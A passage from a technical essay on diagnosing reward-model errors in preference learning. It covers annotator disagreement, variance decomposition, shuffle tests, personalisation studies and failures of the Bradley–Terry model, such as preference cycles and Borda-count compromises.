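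If the residual stays near 0.20, the next step is to train a larger model on the same votes. If the residual then shrinks, the smaller model lacked capacity, although some of the gain may come from better estimation, since larger models also tend to learn more from each vote. If size makes no difference, the developer can add the suspected missing input, for example by putting a fact-checker's verdict into the text. If the residual disappears only then, it was due to missing information.

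*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of such curves. It trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes. On tests with planted flaws, such as factual errors, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. The paper suggests that well-known weaknesses of reward models may come from too little training data, which would make them estimation error. On questions with checkable answers, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones.

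On tests of people's subjective preferences, results showed no clear trend with the amount of training data or model size. This could be a noise floor, but the researchers offer another explanation, which is that their models became more neutral about style with more training, while some test votes rewarded longer or richer responses. If so, style would predict the models' errors. Training on more StackExchange votes wouldn't help, because the test votes come from different people judging different things. A lack of improvement with scale is evidence about noise only if the training and test votes come from the same source.

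Curves can also look flat because they rise slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced human voters with a large reward model, added varying amounts of noise, and trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. On such a curve, the final doubling contributes only about a tenth of the total gain, so a developer who saw just that part might conclude that learning had stopped. Pooling whatever data is available isn't a substitute for extending the curve. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets did worse than one trained on a curated mixture.

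Restricting the model can also help with the diagnosis. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model propose ten dimensions that might matter to people choosing between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. In two experiments with about 450 people each, steering a model of each person's choices towards those dimensions improved its predictions of new choices. A restriction can't expand what the model is able to express, so the improvement must have come from reducing estimation error. Each person had made few choices, while the embeddings had 4,096 dimensions.

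Janková and colleagues separate the two kinds of error in a single test. They remove from the auditor's predictions almost everything that the original regression could have expressed with different weights. If what remains still predicts the residuals, badly estimated weights can't be the reason. A developer could do this for a reward model's final layer, which is a simple weighted sum. It would be harder for the rest of the network, which their proofs don't cover.

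### Null results and unwanted patterns

If the auditor finds nothing, there may still be effects from features it didn't have, or effects too small to detect with its data. With 5,000 comparisons, it would usually miss a feature that shifts votes by one percentage point. Researchers can test what the auditor is able to detect by changing some votes according to a chosen feature, so that the size of the effect is known, and seeing whether the auditor finds it.

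*UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which response the benchmark marks as correct. It found many in most categories, including section headers in questions about facts, but for precise instruction-following none of 95 candidates was significant. *UNMASK* acknowledges that this category may have no surface pattern, or may have one that its features can't describe. Features can miss a lot of structure. In Anthropic's data, the 32 features reach an AUC of only 0.587, while a reward model reaches 0.789. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness, so their features would probably miss the false dates too.

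A feature that does predict the residuals may be one the reward model should not learn. If annotators favour whichever response is on the left, screen position will predict the errors of any model that reads only the text, but it says nothing about which response is better. The developer can estimate the effect and then discard it, by training with

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + b\,s\big),$$

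where $s$ is +1 if the first response was on the left and −1 if it was on the right. With $b = 0.2$, the left response wins 55 percent of the votes between two equally good ones. The scores $r$ then go into the third step of RLHF without $b$. This requires a record of the screen order. Shuffling the responses after collection, as Movva and colleagues do, balances the stored order but can't recover which response was on the left.

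Other features are harder to classify. The strong dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment probably doesn't reflect annotators' views, since 75 percent of them describe themselves as left-leaning or centrist. In the examples Movva and colleagues examined, sustainability was irrelevant to the request, such as a request for ideas on what to wear to a formal event. A reward model should learn to penalise irrelevance, but it might learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

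On Arena, users voted against refusals even when the request was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing gives 25 percent), and its other abilities did not measurably decline. Whether a response is a refusal should now help predict where that model disagrees with ordinary Arena votes. These disagreements count as errors, but a developer who wants a safe chatbot would leave them in place.

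## Does disagreement follow who votes or what is compared?

Disagreement depends on both who votes and which responses are compared. People have lasting differences in preference, most measurably in how much they favor longer responses, and some pairs of responses would split almost any group of voters. Vote counts alone don't show how much each factor contributes. The developer needs to record annotators' identities if a reward model's errors depend on who voted, while a better model of the text or a clearer question might help if the errors depend on the responses.

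### Reasons for contested votes

One way to find the causes of disagreement is to read the contested comparisons, as *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four annotators judged each MultiPref comparison and could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement comparisons that the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

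A comparison counted as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This rule selected 39 percent of comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. A sample of 100 contested comparisons from each dataset yielded a list of ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same comparison.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
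|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity or unclear prompts influenced over 75 percent of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

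A plausible reason assigned afterwards need not be the cause of a disagreement. The researchers looked for causes only in contested comparisons. Most pairs of chatbot answers differ somewhat in length or layout, so a coder might find the same causes where all four annotators agreed, or where all four voted at random. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 further comparisons from each dataset and reached kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. This shows that they applied the categories similarly, but not that the differences they coded caused the votes. A better test would ask coders who can't see the votes to label both contested and uncontested comparisons. If they cited length in 40 percent of each, length would not explain why some comparisons split.

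Annotators' own explanations have a similar problem, as the choice-blindness experiment suggested. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined these explanations in PRISM, where 1,396 people rated several responses to each of their own prompts and explained why they chose the best one. The importance people gave to an attribute, such as factuality, closely tracked how well they thought the response performed on it (a standardised association of 0.55), but was almost unrelated to the text feature the researchers designed to measure it (0.03). Some comments did match behaviour. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

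Correctly identifying why annotators disagree may not show whether the disagreement depends on who votes. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes such a server, and the other displays a command prompt. Different people may consistently favour different readings of the request, or the same person may read it differently on another day. We could call this individual taste only if the same people repeatedly took the same side.

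Chance also produces contested comparisons. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, the votes of four randomly chosen people will not be unanimous 59 percent of the time.

A forced choice can create disagreement between people who would accept either response. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants could mark any number of three responses as acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Chua and colleagues see this as a sign of coexisting cultural and practical viewpoints. But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if those acceptances had been independent, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The 79 percent figure therefore shows that many responses were good enough, but the evidence for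 distinct viewpoints comes from the participants' written reasons.

### How confident are reward models on contested comparisons?

Zhang and colleagues also report that reward models were about as confident on comparisons where annotators disagreed as on those where they agreed, whether trained on majority labels or on every vote. Where annotators agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79 percent. Training on every vote lowered this to 67 percent.

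They trained another model to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its average score gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 on contested comparisons and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. So the model's scores did vary with disagreement, but the gap was back up to 1.34 where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

The researchers then treated a small score gap as a sign of strong disagreement. Their Bradley–Terry models identified strongly contested comparisons with an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that output a distribution of scores had AUCs of up to 0.65.

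These results do not necessarily mean that the predicted vote shares are wrong. Majority labels make a 3–1 vote look the same as a unanimous one, so a model trained on them should be too confident about single votes. A score gap near zero predicts an even split, which could come from indifference or from strong opposing views. If the test includes pairs that annotators agree are tied, a model that predicts vote shares perfectly would rank those pairs as more contested than a strong 3–1 disagreement.

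### Splitting the variance

If the data include annotators' identities, a developer can measure how much of the variation belongs to the people. Let $y_{ijt}$ be the vote of annotator $i$ on comparison $j$ on occasion $t$, equal to 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, and write

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + c_j + a_i + g_{ij} + e_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $c_j$ is the difference between comparison $j$'s vote share and $\mu$, and $a_i$ is annotator $i$'s general tendency. The interaction $g_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s lasting leaning on comparison $j$, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The variances of $c_j$, $a_i$, $g_{ij}$ and $e_{ijt}$ add up to the variance of the votes.

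When the responses are in random order, $a_i$ should be close to zero, because nobody's tastes favour the first response in general, so tastes appear in the interaction instead. If nobody votes twice on a comparison, the interaction can't be separated from momentary variation, which is why the between-minus-within formula needs repeats. But if the developer suspects a particular taste, recording the votes differently can reveal it without repeats. The table applies this to the earlier readers with fixed tastes for long or short answers.

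| Annotators | A vote counts as 1 if it goes to | Comparison | Annotator | Interaction | Momentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | The first response | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Fixed tastes | The longer response | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Coin tosses | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With single votes, the first and third rows look identical because only the sum of the last two columns is visible. In the second row, each reader's taste shows up across comparisons. For example, a reader who likes long answers picks the longer one about 18 times in 20.

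Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each person's ratings of PRISM responses rose or fell with each of 12 features. They separated the part of this weight that stayed with the person from the part that changed between that person's conversations. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant lasting component for five features. This component was largest for length, where the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9 percent of people would rate longer answers lower, other things being equal.

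For most features, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. This suggests that what someone is asking about matters as well as who they are. For example, people on average rewarded length more when they had written a long prompt or chosen a controversial topic. But the evidence for lasting differences between people depends on the statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions was much less precise and could not rule out that there are no such differences for length.

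On rating scales, much of the variance between judges may come from differences in strictness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) split the variance in AI judges' safety ratings and attributed 43.8 percent to the choice of judge and 16.7 percent to the interaction between judge and item. A strict judge and a lenient one may still rank two responses the same way, so figures like these don't show how often judges would disagree when comparing responses.

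The size of the variance also doesn't show whether people want opposite things or the same things to different degrees. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compared these possibilities in ten datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, it was enough to assume that everyone valued the same qualities but weighted them differently. For artworks, 28 percent of raters leaned the opposite way from the population on abstract versus figurative art. That share was much smaller in a different sample of raters judging the same artworks, so the amount of conflict depended on the raters as well as the art.

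### Shuffling annotators' identities

A shuffle test checks whether votes depend on who casts them. The developer first computes a statistic that would be large if annotators had lasting tastes, such as how much they differ in how often they pick the longer response. The developer then shuffles the names attached to the votes within each comparison, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling preserves each comparison's vote count but removes any link between votes and particular people. If the original statistic exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is unlikely to explain it.

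*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that participants in a study of emotions agreed only modestly with one another, yet differed in highly repeatable ways. Each participant rated 30 scenarios on 17 dimensions. The researchers measured how each person's ratings departed from those of others who had seen the same scenario, then compared the departures in one half of the person's ratings with those in the other half. The correlation was 0.66, but it fell to −0.02 when the researchers shuffled participants' identities.

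To test a group difference, the developer should shuffle group labels among people while keeping each person's votes together. *GRASP* (2023) uses this method because ordinary significance tests assume that votes are independent, but votes by the same person or on the same item are related. Without it, one eccentric expert who votes on 500 comparisons could make experts as a whole look different. Testing many groups also requires a correction for false positives.

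Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, compare real groups of annotators with random groups of the same size. Their statistic measures how far the ratings of a comment form separate peaks. They warn that pooling comments can hide a group difference. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the two groups' ratings may look the same once the comments are pooled. They therefore analyze each comment separately, and find consistent differences by gender and race in four datasets about toxicity and hate speech. They conclude that reliable estimates need no more than 20 annotators per comment.

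They also argue that some polarisation does not fit any grouping of the available annotators. They found this in datasets with five or six ratings per comment but not in those with 70 or more. But their search accepts any group of at least three people whose ratings form a single peak, and among 70 people it is easy to find three who happen to agree. Such a group doesn't explain the disagreement unless its members also agree on other comments.

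A positive shuffle test shows that votes depend on who casts them. Like repeated votes, it can't show whether annotators hold different values or read the instructions differently.

### Do experts and crowdworkers prefer different responses?

*Whose Gold?* compares MultiPref's two annotator pools, crowdworkers and screened experts. The main analysis avoids tie-breaking rules by using only the 2,885 of 10,461 comparisons where the two votes within each pool matched. The pools gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent of 246 comparisons.

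These rates sound like evidence that the pools want different things. But two pairs of people from the same population will sometimes be unanimous in opposite directions. If both pools have the same vote share $p$ and nobody declares a tie, the reversal rate among comparisons with two unanimous pools is

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)^2}.$$

At $p = 0.82$, this is 8.8 percent, almost the reported rate. If half the comparisons were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, it would be 10 percent.

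Allowing for ties makes the match closer. Suppose that on every comparison in both pools, 66 percent of votes go to one response, 16 percent to the other and 18 percent to a tie.

| Outcome | One shared population | Reported for MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 51% | 50.1% |
| Both pools are unanimous | 24% | 27.6% |
| Unanimous pools give different labels | 21% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous pools name opposite winners | 9.2% | 9.2% |

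The match shows that the reported figures could arise without any difference between experts and crowdworkers. It isn't evidence that the two pools are identical, because the assumed shares were fitted to those figures.

A shuffle test would tell more. It would use every comparison on which the four annotators split two against two. Four people can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and only one puts the two experts together. If the pools don't differ, the experts should therefore oppose the crowdworkers in a third of these comparisons. The reported rate implies about 265 cases of experts against crowdworkers, which is what chance predicts if about 800 comparisons split two against two. If only 600 did, chance would predict 200, and 265 would be more than five standard errors too many. Because the same people vote repeatedly, the developer should then shuffle the expert and crowdworker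 labels by person, keeping each person's votes together, as *GRASP* recommends.

Some other results in *Whose Gold?* are better evidence of a difference between crowd and expert votes. On comparisons where the judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders, three AI judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two pools had the same vote shares, the expected gap would be zero. On all comparisons, however, the gaps fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. A gap could also arise if experts' votes were noisier and therefore harder for any judge to match.

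Switching pools also shifted the six chatbots' win rates, and these shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If each chatbot took part in about 3,500 comparisons, independent sampling noise would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 points. The excess hints at a real difference between the pools, although repeated votes by the same people and the rule for ties may account for some of it. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both pools, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because *Whose Gold?* estimates that shifts of the same size would change the order of a ten-chatbot ranking 86 percent of the time.

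*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) directly tested whether two pools of readers differed when choosing between passages by human writers and by AI. When GPT-4o worked only from a prompt, readers with a graduate degree in creative writing chose its style with an estimated probability of 32 percent, significantly lower than the 53 percent for other college-educated readers. After the AI was fine-tuned on an author's work, both groups preferred its passages, the general readers more strongly. The direction of the experts' preference therefore depended on which passages they compared.

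When two groups of readers judge different texts, it is much harder to tell whether their disagreement comes from the readers or the texts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate model of each reader's preferences and found two clusters, one mostly of general readers and the other mostly of critics and experts. But the general readers and the experts came from different datasets, so the clusters may partly reflect differences in the texts they judged.

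### Separating group differences from careless votes

Statistical models that estimate annotators' reliability usually assume one correct label per item, so they tend to treat a dissenting minority as careless. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, instead allow each group of annotators its own correct label. Let $T_{jk}$ be the preferred response of group $k$ on comparison $j$. An annotator $i$ from that group gives this label with probability $\theta_i$ and otherwise votes according to a personal habit $\xi_i$, such as always picking the first response:

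$$P(y_{ij} = a) = \theta_i\,\mathbf{1}[a = T_{jk}] + (1-\theta_i)\,\xi_i(a).$$

The developer supplies the groups, and the method estimates everything else from the votes.

Suppose every annotator pays attention 80 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so that 90 percent of votes match the label of the annotator's group. Seven members of one group choose response A, and three members of another choose B. A model with a single correct label gives odds of 6,561 to 1 for A and counts the three votes for B as mistakes. NUTMEG, which estimates a label for each group, gives odds of 729 to 1 that the second group prefers B. If only one member of that group had voted, the odds would be 9 to 1, leaving a 10 percent chance that the vote was a mistake.

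Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 500 items and five votes per item. A fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority group. The researchers varied how often the groups disagreed and how often people voted carelessly. Averaged over all runs, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has one correct label. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, though it overestimated disagreement between groups when it was rare and underestimated it when it was common. Raising the rate of careless votes from zero to 25 percent reduced accuracy on the minority's labels by about 4 percent.

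Recovering a smaller group's labels takes far more votes per item. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20 percent of items and 10 percent of votes were careless. When the minority made up 30 percent of voters, five votes per item were enough to recover its labels with 92 percent accuracy, only 12 points above the 80 percent achieved by copying the majority's labels. A minority of 10 percent would have needed more than 15 votes per item to reach the same accuracy. With five votes per item, 59 percent of items have no voter from a group that small.

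The simulated annotators followed NUTMEG's assumptions, including that all attentive members of a group agree. Real people with the same background often disagree. If half the members of each group like long answers and half like short ones, NUTMEG may mistake one half for careless voters. On real data, labels from NUTMEG helped a model predict how different demographic groups rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups may not have differed systematically in their offensiveness votes.

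### Does knowing the annotator improve predictions?

The third test compares how well two models predict new votes by the same annotators. One model is trained on the text alone, and the other is also given each annotator's identity or past votes. If the second model predicts better, this shows that some of the disagreement depends on who votes. The text-only model has to be strong, because otherwise the annotator information may just make up for something that model should have learned from the text.

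Chen and colleagues ran this test on PRISM, whose participants had a median of six conversations each. A simple model without personal information ordered 65.8 percent of response pairs correctly. Adding weights learned from the person's other conversations lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, and adding demographics and experience lowered it by 0.55. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 points, whereas a better text-only model gained 1.11. Improving the simple model's use of the text would therefore have helped more than adding personal information.

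The small gains do not mean that people are alike, because six conversations are too few to learn most people's tastes. When the researchers estimated feature weights separately from two halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.02. But simulated people with lasting differences of the estimated size produced similar correlations, from 0.006 to 0.044, and doubling those differences raised the correlation to at most 0.133. This test can therefore miss differences that the variance analysis detects.

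In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation by inviting 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot was trained on the participant's own earlier ratings and another on everyone's combined ratings. A third had a description of the participant in its prompt, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot without extra training.

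| Chatbot | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Most of the benefit came from training on human ratings in general, while the individual training added about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This gain was statistically significant for ratings but not for which chatbot people ranked first after a full conversation. Personal descriptions did poorly largely because the answers were shorter.

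Participants were also inconsistent within the same session, ranking their highest-rated chatbot first in only 68.8 percent of trials. This noise makes any advantage of personalisation harder to see. Tastes may have changed over two years, though 92 percent of participants still agreed with the preferences they had originally written.

Gains from personalisation tend to be larger on data in which people disagree strongly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that their performance differed by up to 36 percent when users strongly disagreed. But two of the datasets use simulated voters, who never contradict themselves. In one of these, the designers gave the voters directly opposing preferences, so nearly every comparison is contested. The third contains human votes on Reddit summaries from the five busiest annotators.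 Each of them matched the majority 81 to 87 percent of the time, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that personalisation has little to offer there. They describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a good pooled model's accuracy and how consistently people agree with themselves, but nobody had measured that consistency for the summaries.

The choice of test data can also make personalisation look more useful than it is in ordinary use. To build a benchmark, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model classified as suitable for personalisation, and comparisons on which five AI judges disagreed. This left 1,338 comparisons from 33,000 Arena conversations. Gains on this benchmark apply to the selected cases and don't measure how much of the disagreement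 in the full dataset depends on who votes.

In Higashi's study, using more ratings from a person improved predictions of that person's other ratings. For face attractiveness, 20 ratings raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.59 to 0.62. For artworks, the correlation rose by 0.09 with 20 ratings and 0.12 with 100, and the model also predicted ratings of artworks absent from its training data. A developer who wants to know whether disagreement depends on who votes might therefore learn more from 100 votes by each of 50 people than from five votes by each of 1,000.

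## Could the assumed model of human choice be wrong?

The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even if a developer has unlimited votes and no annotator ever makes a mistake. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Of three equal-sized groups of annotators, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every pair splits 67–33, and the majorities form a cycle. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equal, so the model predicts 50 percent for every pair.

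This is misspecification in the strict sense, because a predictor that read both responses together could learn the 67 percent from the text alone. A larger network with the same final formula would not remove it. Several of the earlier checks would make it look like noise, since two annotators agree only 56 percent of the time and the model is perfectly calibrated if the responses are in random order.

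Changing the formula wouldn't help either, as long as each response has one score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) requires only that the response most people prefer in each pair have the higher score. No set of scores can meet even that requirement when the majority preferences form a cycle. Each annotator's own ranking is consistent, so the cycle appears only when the votes are pooled.

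### Tests that need only one vote per comparison

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around a loop must cancel:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \succ B) + \operatorname{logit} P(B \succ C) + \operatorname{logit} P(C \succ A) = 0.$$

In the three-group example, each term is 0.69, so the sum is 2.08. Smaller departures rule out less. The table assumes that A beats B and B beats C, each with 60 percent of the votes.

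| Votes for A over C | What the three shares rule out |
|---|---|
| 69% | Nothing, since Bradley–Terry fits exactly |
| 65% | Bradley–Terry, but not every formula based on score gaps |
| 55% | Every formula in which the vote share rises with the score gap |
| 45% | Any scores that agree with all three majorities |

These tests can work without repeat votes because they look for contradictions between comparisons. Suppose a developer has many prompts with three responses each, and asks a different, randomly chosen annotator about each of the three pairs. Sometimes the three votes will form a loop by chance. Let $p$ and $q$ be the vote shares for the two smaller score gaps and $s$ the share for the largest, each counted towards the higher-scored response. If vote shares rise with score gaps, $s$ is at least as large as $p$ and $q$, and the probability of a loop is

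$$pq(1-s) + (1-p)(1-q)s \;\le\; m(1-m) \;\le\; \tfrac14, \qquad m = \max(p,q).$$

A loop rate reliably above 25 percent therefore rules out every such formula. In the three-group example the rate is 33 percent, and with 1,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.5 points. A rate below 25 percent proves little, because a few cyclic prompts could be mixed in with many that have a clear winner. Each of the three pairs also has to be judged by a different annotator, because one person with a consistent ranking would never produce a loop. Comparisons taken from one labeler's ranking, as in the InstructGPT data, therefore can't reveal a cycle among labelers.

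Singh and Davidov (2026) give a more general test in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. They split the average outcomes into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, fit the scores by least squares, and test whether the remaining error is larger than chance would produce. One version handles large sets of items with at most one comparison per pair. Their main results are for numerical outcomes, such as winning margins in basketball, but they also discuss an extension to either-or votes. In the basketball data, they found persistent cycles among professional teams.

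The test provably has no power if the comparisons contain no closed loops. This is a serious obstacle for reward models because many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and the formula can fit any vote share between two responses by adjusting their score gap. A developer who wants to test the formula has to collect votes on at least three responses to the same prompt. The amount of data also matters, and *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) analyses how well any test of the formula can perform.

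AI judges can violate the formula as well. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether sampling noise around a single ranking could explain language models' inconsistent choices, and rejected that explanation for every combination of model and dataset. A developer who replaces human votes with a language model's therefore can't assume the new votes will fit the formula better.

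### Votes on similar chatbots

The largest test on human votes uses Arena, where one score per chatbot should fix how often any chatbot beats any other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of its votes. Votes alone can't identify which pairs depart from the formula, so they sorted pairs by how closely the chatbots were related before looking at the votes. They then estimated a multiplier $k$ for each kind of pair:

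$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(k\,(s_i - s_j)\big),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the chatbots' scores and unrelated pairs have $k = 1$.

In votes between versions of the same chatbot, the log-odds of the higher-scored version winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied, which raises a predicted 70 percent to 76 percent. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of model from the same generation and 1.12 for other chatbots from the same company. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7 percent of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, while their results against other chatbots implied 60.3 percent.

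A likely reason is that people compare two similar answers on the few details that differ, so a small advantage decides the vote. When the answers are very different, taste matters more. People also declared more ties between related chatbots, and when the analysis included ties, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.21, while the other two multipliers hardly changed. Results from a smaller set of votes a year later were in the same direction.

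Bakshi and colleagues do not claim the same effect for reward models. Arena's scores average over prompts and voters, and differences among either could produce the pattern. But a developer can run the same test on a reward model by estimating separate multipliers for pairs of responses from the same chatbot and pairs from different chatbots. This requires only one vote per comparison. If the same-chatbot multiplier is larger, a model that uses one multiplier for both overestimates the noise in votes on similar responses.

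On Arena, correcting the formula improved predictions for related chatbots but barely changed the leaderboard's order. Models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry did. Cycles between chatbots therefore seem to be weak when averaged over many prompts, though cycles between responses to a single prompt could be stronger.

### How training compromises between votes it can't fit

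When no set of scores fits the votes, training still produces scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes a response wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each response any score. At the lowest loss, every response $a$ then satisfies

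$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b).$$

The model may be wrong about individual pairs, but the wins it predicts for each response add up to that response's actual total. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

In one example, 60 percent of people value response A at 10 and the other 40 percent value it at 0. For response B, 90 percent value it at 3, including everyone who values A at 10, and the other 10 percent value it at 1. Everyone values response C at 2. People always choose the response they value more.

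| Comparison | Actual votes for the first | Best Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% |
| A against C | 60% | 74% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% |

A has the highest average value, and most people prefer it to either alternative. The reward model still ranks B first because B wins more votes in total.

The example also shows a gap in the residual test. The errors are +14, −14 and +14 percentage points, and they cancel for each response. In general, when each response has its own freely fitted score, an auditor that only adds up differences in features, such as length or number of lists, cannot detect any remaining pattern. The auditor has to include terms that depend on both responses together, for instance by letting the effect of length vary with how similar the responses are.

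A Borda count also ignores how much each vote matters to the person casting it, so in the Pell Grant example, the majority's slight inconvenience outweighs the minority's large benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators under a Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by voting against their favourite response's closest rival. Such votes would follow a pattern that doesn't reflect the annotators' real preferences.

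They also prove that if the hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every response, the learned scores rank responses by their average value, even if the variation doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted probabilities may still be wrong. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when people agree about some responses and differ sharply about others.

### Compromises that nobody wants

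Pooling preferences from annotators with opposite tastes can favour a response in the middle. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulate one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. The first prefers lukewarm coffee to hot, and the second prefers it to iced. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee to both, although neither enjoys it.

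The researchers call this annotator misspecification and reproduced it with sentences, using one simulated annotator who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones. The trained language model produced many medium-length sentences. When the votes came from a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to produce both. They separated the two coffee drinkers without recording who had cast each vote, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

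If individuals follow the Bradley–Terry formula but have different scores, the population generally doesn't follow it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that the learned ranking can then depend on which responses the developer chose to compare. In its example, two equal groups value three responses as follows:

| Response | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
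| 3 | 4 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses, the model ranks response 2 above response 1. At 4 percent, it ranks response 1 above response 2, even with unlimited votes. The paper also estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 20 percent of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the learned ranking.

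A developer can also test the model by changing how much weight each comparison gets. With enough data, a correctly specified model learns the same scores whichever comparisons get more weight. The developer can train one model with extra weight on, say, pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and others with the same weights shuffled randomly among the pairs. If the first model's scores differ from the others' scores by more than those differ from one another, the formula or the features are probably wrong. The test doesn't require repeat votes, but with little data, estimation error could make all the models differ and hide the effect.

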